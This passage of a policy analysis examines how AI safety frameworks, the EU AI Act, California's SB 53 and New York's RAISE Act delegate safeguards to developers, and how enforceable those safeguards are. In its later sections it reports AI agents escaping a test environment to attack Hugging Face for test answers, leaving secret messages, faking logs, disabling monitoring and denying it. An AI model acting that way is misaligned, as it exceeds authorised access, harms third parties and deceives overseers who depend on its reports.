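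GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It praises the new Risk Reports and published safety goals for their transparency, although both rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also warns that other companies may use the revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

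Other revisions since 2025 went in both directions.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its commitment to define tests for the next safety level before it develops models at the current one | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust requirements in response to a rival's release | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
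| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its promise to hold back unsafe models with plans, public goals and Risk Reports | Looser on release, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind strengthens security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside review of Risk Reports | Stricter |
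| July 2026 | Anthropic requires itself to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report, but shares the full text with fewer employees | Mixed |

The March 2025 change weakened a promise that directly concerned readiness. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. As a signatory of the EU's Code, it must still define at least one risk tier that its models have not yet reached.

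Anthropic made the May 2025 change about a week before it activated the protections affected. The company gave a substantive reason, arguing that large numbers of users getting past the safeguards posed a greater biological risk than a few employees stealing the weights. But lowering a requirement just before it takes effect makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company changed its mind about the risk or could not meet the standard in time.

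### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Its framework calls for safeguards during the development of a model at that level, so OpenAI had little time to put them in place. It also had to decide whether its promise to halt applied to a capability that it could not rule out but had not confirmed.

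The following month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

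This is good evidence that a company's own standards can stop a release, even at a commercial cost. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. Most customers would never notice a weak filter against biological weapons, so a company has less commercial reason to hold back a model with one.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of reviewers to grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again received the highest overall grade and led in five areas, helped by its transparency and comparatively established framework. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from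 fourth to seventh.

The three companies with failing grades were xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which came last. The index measures more than the content of frameworks, so a company can get a low grade without breaking its promises. But Mistral and xAI have both promised a "state-of-the-art" framework under the EU's Code.

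## Do codes and standards arrive before the capabilities they govern?

Frameworks, codes and standards can only help with the readiness problem if they exist before the capabilities they govern. The table compares the dates of the rules with the dates on which developers said that a model needed or might need new safeguards.

| Date | Rules | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice is due | |
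| May 2025 | | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it cannot rule out significant help with biological weapons |
| 10 July 2025 | The drafters publish the Code | |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for new general-purpose models | |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, which finds software vulnerabilities on its own |
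| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the EU duties | |
| 7 August 2026 | | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| November 2026 | | Anthropic declares its threshold for AI-accelerated research met |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect | |
| May 2027 | California's criteria for bodies that verify safety claims are due | |
| August 2027 | EU duties begin for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 | |

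Anthropic activated its protections against biological weapons some weeks before the Code appeared. Meeting the May deadline would have made little difference, because the duties only began in August, and then only for new models. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. That later deadline applies to Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic thought such protections might be necessary.

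The Code came out nine months before Mythos and lists large-scale cyberattacks among the four risks that signatories must always consider. But Anthropic itself chose to restrict access to Mythos. The Code does not specify how capable a model has to be before a company should limit access to it, and in April 2026 the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

The US government had no rule ready, so it improvised. CSIS reports that a federal centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June an export control directive blocked access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. A government can evidently act within about two months of a worrying release. However, citizenship is a crude basis for preventing misuse, because the rule shuts out legitimate foreign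 users, such as a French hospital's security team, and doesn't stop criminals who are US citizens.

### The request for high-risk standards

The EU has already tried to have detailed technical rules for AI written to a deadline. The rules were for high-risk AI systems, a different category from the most capable models. High-risk systems include software for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI components in products such as medical devices and toys. The AI Act sets general requirements for these systems, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and relies on harmonised standards for the detail.

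CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked them to produce standards by April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. That deadline would have left companies 15 months to adapt before the first duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

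By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). In April 2025, when the standards were due, Kroet reported that they would not be ready until 2026. The June 2025 decision replaced the old request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. Their slides for national officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the decision did. The slides projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so companies would have received them around or after the date they had to comply.

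### Why the committee was late

The slides attribute the delay to the technical complexity of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who joined the committee having never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about the committee's work, adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and an already tight timeline. He also mentions disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation rules and governance.

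Some of this delay is ordinary. Smith points out that the revision of a European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade, and that makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025.

His other explanation, which matters more for AI safety, is that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The request made this problem hard to avoid because it told the committee to reflect the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which it defined as resting on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. Under that definition, a committee has to wait until practitioners agree, and on many of these questions they had not. The Code of Practice, by contrast, uses "state of the art" to mean work at the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice.

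Wide participation was supposed to make the standards legitimate, but outsiders doubted that it was working. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting, and asked for the experts' affiliations. The complaint echoed Benda's earlier worry about who sits on standards committees. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had informed the group it held no documents showing the affiliations, although seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. In late November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

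The standards bodies then cut some of the consultation to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced in October that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, the bodies would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. This trade-off was reasonable, but a company may build its compliance system around a text with known faults that the committee has put off correcting.

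### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act allowed the Commission to write its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", if standards were late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, reported that officials had ruled this out for now because they lacked the time and resources.

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission had proposed to link their start to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under the Digital Omnibus, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those original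 dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

In the recitals, the European Union justifies the delay partly by the late arrival of "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance". The Commission had not planned to write any common specifications, which is why those were late. The EU also cites member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules, so the standards committee was not solely responsible for the delay.

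This is the clearest case of delegation leading to delay. The legislature set a duty, left the detail to a committee, and suspended the duty when the committee could not produce it. The AI Act did not require the suspension, because harmonised standards are voluntary and a company can prove in other ways that its system is accurate or robust. Those other ways are harder and more expensive, especially for a small company, and lawmakers decided that keeping the date was not worth the extra cost.

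The Omnibus delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products, but some systems will escape them for much longer. Under the Act's grace period, a type of system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus moved this cut-off to the new start dates and clarified that one unit sold before then is enough to cover the whole product line. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can still sell that version in 2030 without meeting the duties.

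The Commission's proposal had the same two dates as outer limits, so the duties could have started sooner if the standards were ready, but not later. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but lawmakers had fixed dates before and moved them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would have preferred lighter duties, but people who want strict duties could make the same complaint about the delay.

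### What the committee has produced

On 12 July 2026, four days after the Omnibus was signed, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The process took almost 41 months from the first request to that date.

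EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "changes everything", covers quality management, or how a company organises responsibilities, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. This is probably the easiest of the ten areas, because companies in other industries have run quality management systems for decades. The standards for questions specific to AI are less advanced. A draft on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still in development. The Commission's request expires at the end of February 2027.

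### Why general-purpose models took another path

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, although no standard existed for them, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The EU can therefore choose to enforce an open-ended safety duty without waiting for a standard.

The EU had several advantages with general-purpose AI models that it lacked with high-risk systems. The Code gave companies something to follow until standards were ready. Its safety chapter was written for an expected 5 to 15 companies, most of them with large legal departments, whereas high-risk duties fall on thousands of businesses, many of them small. The Commission supervises the models itself, so it did not need 27 member states to set up authorities first. The Code was also easier to write because it could require each company to set its own thresholds and acceptance criteria, while the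 standards request asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

Even so, the Commission could not impose fines for the first year after the duties took effect. Latham & Watkins note that the Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith.

Nobody is writing a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, finds that the Commission has not yet requested one, and a harmonised standard has to start with a request. The Commission instead describes the Code as a similar practical tool. If the Commission sent a request now and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would arrive in spring 2030. The work could go faster because the committee already exists, or slower because a standard for biological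 safeguards would be harder to write than one for quality management.

### How far do models advance in the meantime?

METR's estimates of how quickly AI improves give a rough sense of how much it may advance during these delays. METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in the most recent part of that period. METR later found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before, which suggests that the doubling time may now be shorter than four months.

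The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Code appeared 11.3 months later. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it would have doubled about 2.8 times in that period (11.3 ÷ 4), which is about a sevenfold increase (2^2.8 ≈ 7). If a model could do one-hour tasks when the Act entered into force, its successors would have been able to do seven-hour tasks by the time the Code appeared.

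| Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months each (growth in task length) | Doublings at 4 months each (growth in task length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the AI Act's entry into force to the Code | 11.3 | 1.6 (3 times) | 2.8 (7 times) |
| From the first standards request to the first harmonised standard | 40.7 | 5.8 (56 times) | 10.2 (about 1,200 times) |
| Postponement of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 | 2.3 (5 times) | 4 (16 times) |
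| Two years, the review interval that the chairs of the Code suggested | 24 | 3.4 (11 times) | 6 (64 times) |

The figure of 1,200 is too high for the period since May 2023, because the faster pace did not hold throughout it. But even at the slower rate, models had changed greatly by the time people finished a standard they began drafting in 2023.

The calculation does not show that the risk grew 56-fold, because the length of the software tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to whether it can help with a virus. One doubling may also cross a dangerous threshold while the next three cross none. The connection is weaker still for high-risk systems. A recruitment program can discriminate against applicants whether or not the best models can work alone for a day, so here the number of doublings measures how slow the procedure is more than any growth in danger.

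A text can remain useful after models improve. The Code's instruction to define a risk tier above the company's current model would make as much sense after six doublings as it does today. But a clause requiring 200 hours of attacks by human testers might make less sense if attackers can by then run thousands of AI agents against the filter. Delay does the most damage to specific rules, which are also the ones an inspector can check.

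### Can the faster texts keep up?

Defenders of delegation can reply that standards are the slowest form of delegation and that the others can change in weeks. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and what a state-of-the-art clause requires changes as practice advances, without anyone rewriting the clause.

Anthropic has come close to that speed. Its voluntary policy went from version 3.0 in late February 2026 to version 3.4 on 8 July, about one revision every five weeks. Other developers have been slower. xAI published versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. Google DeepMind revised its September 2025 framework seven months later, in April 2026. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the *Preparedness Framework* that defined the term was 16 months old. Developers have thus typically taken months rather than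 weeks to revise their frameworks, though all of these companies were much faster than the standards committee.

Frequent updates are useful only if they improve the safeguards. A company can loosen its framework as quickly as it can tighten it, and some of Anthropic's revisions relaxed a promise.

The Code has changed less than the frameworks. The Commission published guidance on one of its commitments in October 2026, but the measures were still those of July 2025. By then Mythos had come out and AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, called these developments a seismic shift in systemic risk. They asked EU leaders to enforce the existing Code fully and to build the capacity to verify what companies report.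 That suggests they saw the lack of enforcement as more urgent than the age of the text.

In principle, state-of-the-art clauses adapt faster. The AI Act's duty to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter as soon as someone publishes a better method. But nobody can say with confidence which methods qualify, and a provider may not find out until the Commission challenges its choice or the Court of Justice rules on it. The Commission could not begin enforcing the duty until August 2026.

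Provisions written into the statutes are slower to change. SB 53 defines which incidents developers must report. In September 2026, less than nine months after the Act took effect, the California Governor's Office told state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to widen that definition to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents. Even if the agencies meet that deadline, the definition will stay the same until the Legislature amends it.

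Updating a document is also much quicker than building the safeguard it describes. Anthropic took about seven months to go from describing its planned classifiers to activating them, which is one doubling at METR's slower rate and nearly two at the faster one. OpenAI could have added a requirement to its framework in the week it reached its conclusion about Astra, but its engineers would still have had to build and test the safeguard.

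## Can a safeguard that the developer wrote be enforced?

A developer has more reason to finish a promised safeguard on time if somebody can penalise it for failing. To penalise a developer, the European Commission has to show that it breached a duty in the AI Act, for example by failing to mitigate a systemic risk adequately. The Attorneys General of California and New York have to show, under their states' laws, that the developer broke its own framework, failed to publish or report something, or misled the public.

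| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who enforces it?** | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| **What must the enforcer prove?** | An intentional or negligent breach of a duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks | A breach of the developer's own framework, a missing document or incident report, or a misleading statement | Much the same as in California |
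| **What is the maximum fine?** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Can the enforcer demand better safeguards?** | Yes | Not under the Act | Not under the Act |
| **When does enforcement start?** | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Proving that a safeguard was inadequate

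The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one with inadequate safeguards, and obstruction is probably easier to prove.

A case about the filter would be difficult because Article 55 does not specify how far a developer has to reduce a risk. If the developer signed the Code of Practice, the Commission can compare the developer's conduct with the Code and with the acceptance criteria in the developer's own framework. The developer could reply that departing from a voluntary code does not in itself breach the Act. A developer that has not signed would have to justify its own approach.

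The Commission can also act without proving a past breach. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request specific mitigations, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. For the model whose filter stops amateurs but not a determined attacker, the Commission could ask the developer to serve only vetted laboratories until it has a better filter. This would settle what Article 55 requires for that one model, if the Commission's staff know which measure to ask for.

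### Proving that a developer broke its promise

According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer is liable if it fails to comply with its own framework, and the severity of the violation determines the fine. The Attorney General can sue without showing that a safeguard was inadequate or that anyone was hurt. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't, because the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

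Proving a breach requires evidence from inside the company. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years, but it gives the Attorney General no special right to inspect them, so the state must use its general investigative powers. Employees can also provide evidence, but the Act protects those who report dangers or violations only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. A software engineer outside the safety team who notices that somebody has switched off a filter would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

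The maximum fines differ widely. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million. New York's legislature originally set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which the final Act cut to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley. Neither American law defines how to count violations, so a court could conceivably treat each day without a promised safeguard as a separate one. Even then, a hundred violations in California would cost the company in this example at most $100 million, or 0.2% of its annual revenue.

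### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside teams will each spend 200 hours attacking its biological filter, but in a busy launch week they manage only 150 each. The developer has broken its framework, even if the filter is excellent. A competitor that promised "appropriate" testing and spent 20 hours on it has probably complied. A lawyer might well advise the first developer to remove the number of hours from its framework.

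This incentive is weaker in New York, where frameworks must be detailed, and in the EU, where the duty to mitigate applies whatever a company's framework promises. In California, the Attorney General could object that a vague framework is not a "compliant document", but no court has yet decided how specific a framework must be. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make as it begins to implement the Act.

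Still, developers have several reasons to avoid weak or vague frameworks. Because frameworks are public, researchers and journalists can compare them, and a company that promises little may look careless. Investors also want to know about risks, and securities law can punish a company that misinforms them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements discourages a company from advertising strong safeguards while keeping its framework vague. However, a vague framework makes it easier to argue that a statement about it falls under the ban's good-faith exception.

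There is little evidence on which pressure is stronger. The best sign of a problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI keep voluntary policies separate from their frameworks for legal compliance, since breaking a promise made only in a voluntary policy probably can't lead to a fine. The separation may be innocent, because the laws require particular content and a company may want to do more than they require. But if companies promise more only where they can't be fined, the duty to comply is keeping stronger promises out of the compliance frameworks, as critics would expect.

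Even so, Anthropic's voluntary policy contains some numbers, such as its threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A company can evidently find it worthwhile to publish a precise target even when it may be criticized for missing it. A $1 million fine can hardly be a large company's main reason to avoid precision. A public finding that it had broken a safety promise would hurt it more, so concern for its reputation can encourage vagueness as well as discourage it.

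When a company is open about risk, its statements can also be used against it in court. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic had made that statement two days earlier in the document for its share offering, where securities law pushed it to be open about risks.

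### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law's requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the company's first to be treated as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The dispute was over which safeguards the rating required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special measures at this level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to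 have put these measures in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra measures were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the system card it published with the model.

OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense. A model that can find software flaws but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to get out of control than one that can work alone for days. But the same system card promotes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to handle "long-running tasks" involving research and tool use. That may not be the degree of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but without a precise definition an outsider can't tell how much autonomy would count.

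OpenAI may have complied if the system card only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the card narrowed the framework, that was a material change, which SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify within 30 days. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A judge may hesitate to fine a company over a sentence with two plausible meanings, which would let the developer benefit from its own unclear drafting.

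The complaint has not led to any known penalty or ruling. Publication still helped, because it let a small group without access to OpenAI's records identify a possible violation within days. But the group could not establish which safeguards OpenAI had used internally, and SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to sue for the fine.

### Did the 2026 incidents count as "critical"?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other cases in which agents accessed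 outside systems without authorisation.

Containment and monitoring had failed at one of the best-resourced developers, but nobody had died. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An incident is "critical" under the Act if it fits any of four descriptions.

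| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No; there was no known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Almost certainly not; the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No; control was lost, but without known injury |
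| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The fourth description requires no injury. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, found in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The description excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exception probably does not apply because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would falsify records.

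The remaining question is whether the deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test and copying a few datasets falls far short of causing 50 deaths. The state could answer that hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and falsify their records might do far worse on another target. Both positions are reasonable, and the Act gives no further guidance. Snow gave his assessment about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings on the logs. In September his office told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

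A later case may fit better. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). ABC News reported that one agent falsely denied doing so. The agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

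The EU's Code sets a lower threshold for reporting. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is injured, though people disagree about whether the EU's rules cover experimental models.

At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Two weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

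### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He mainly alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects a community's shared rights. Neither the complaint's caption nor Vinyas's (2026) claim-by-claim breakdown in *Vinyas's Shortform* lists a claim under SB 53.

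| Allegation against OpenAI | Law behind the claim | Could SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| It misled the public about the safety of its models and tests | Unfair competition (fraud) | Yes, if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework |
| It developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk | Unfair competition (unfairness) | Only if its framework promised the missing safeguards |
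| Its agents used stolen or false credentials to enter other systems | Unfair competition (fraud) | Not directly |
| Its agents' attacks and its unsafe practices endangered other people's systems | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Not directly |

The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. In the complaint, this allegation supports the charge that the company's public assurances were misleading, although it resembles a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. Under SB 53, the state would have to identify a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company broke. It would also have to connect any misleading statements to catastrophic risk or the framework.

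The older laws also offer stronger remedies. A judge can order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money and surrender profits, none of which SB 53 provides for. The fine is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the two would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion.

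The unfairness claim matters most for delegation because Bonta is asking a court to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards matched the danger. General law may therefore supply the standard for adequate safeguards that California left out of its AI law. But a judge would have to develop that standard after the damage, and other companies could not know in advance what it required.

OpenAI disputes that it was reckless. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack, and to stronger safeguards. The fact that other labs have the same problem is relevant to whether OpenAI acted reasonably, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people. Bonta also criticises the company for removing safeguards during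 experiments. Testers sometimes have to do that to learn what a model can do, so his case is stronger on how OpenAI contained and monitored those tests. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escaped agents, and learned of the Hugging Face attack only when the victim told it, days later.

### Getting the evidence

The California Attorney General's investigation of OpenAI shows how hard it is to check a developer's account. Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and sent mainly public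 information, blog posts and redacted messages. Vinyas finds this allegation, if true, hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statements about the importance of transparency.

Independent investigators could not fill the gap either. METR and Redwood studied 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards worked or how it had responded. An enforcer would need those two assessments most, but SB 53 does not require a developer to let outsiders make them.

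Other states have also turned to general law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Florida, Texas and a group of eight other states have sued. Vinyas reports that some of these states are seeking more disclosure, while others are asking courts to stop OpenAI from testing or developing new models until third parties have verified its safeguards. A court that ordered such a halt would impose the strict default rule that none of the three AI laws contains.

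A court order may come too late to affect the models at issue. Replying to Vinyas, the commenter Garrett Baker doubted that California's suit would move fast enough unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before trial. OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July, and California took four months to file its complaint.

### Does the EU AI Act cover laboratory tests?

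By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay in an isolated environment.

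There is a good argument that the duties also cover development. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. In its guidelines, the Commission also treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, long before release. If the agents ran on early versions of a model that the company later sold, it would be odd to ignore what happened during development. The case for the exemption is stronger for a purely experimental model that never reaches the market. The companies may also object that the July attack took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the companies' duties had applied for almost a year.

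SB 53 avoids this dispute because its definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from developing and storing a model, and it requires frameworks to address internal use. California's law has broader coverage than the EU's, but it sets no standard for whether safeguards are adequate. The EU does impose a duty to mitigate risks, though it may not apply while a model is still in the lab. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot use that duty to demand better containment during the tests in which a developer first learns what its model can do.

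## What are the arguments for and against delegating safeguards?

Defenders of SB 53 accept that it lets companies choose their own safeguards. They think legislators do not yet know enough to specify safeguards themselves, and that the law will produce the evidence they need. Critics think this lack of knowledge is a reason for someone other than the companies to decide what is safe enough.

### The evidence dilemma

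The expert group that Newsom convened in September 2024 took no position on particular bills, but it supplied much of the reasoning behind SB 53. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", a term taken from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence and models suddenly improve, it may be too late to reduce the risk.

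*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, adds that a premature response can entrench a policy that doesn't work. (Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so their agreement is not independent support.) Suppose California had required every developer in 2024 to train its models to refuse questions about a list of dangerous viruses. The companies would have built their compliance around that list. If attackers had then learned to get past the refusals in an afternoon, the rule would have protected nobody, even with every developer complying.

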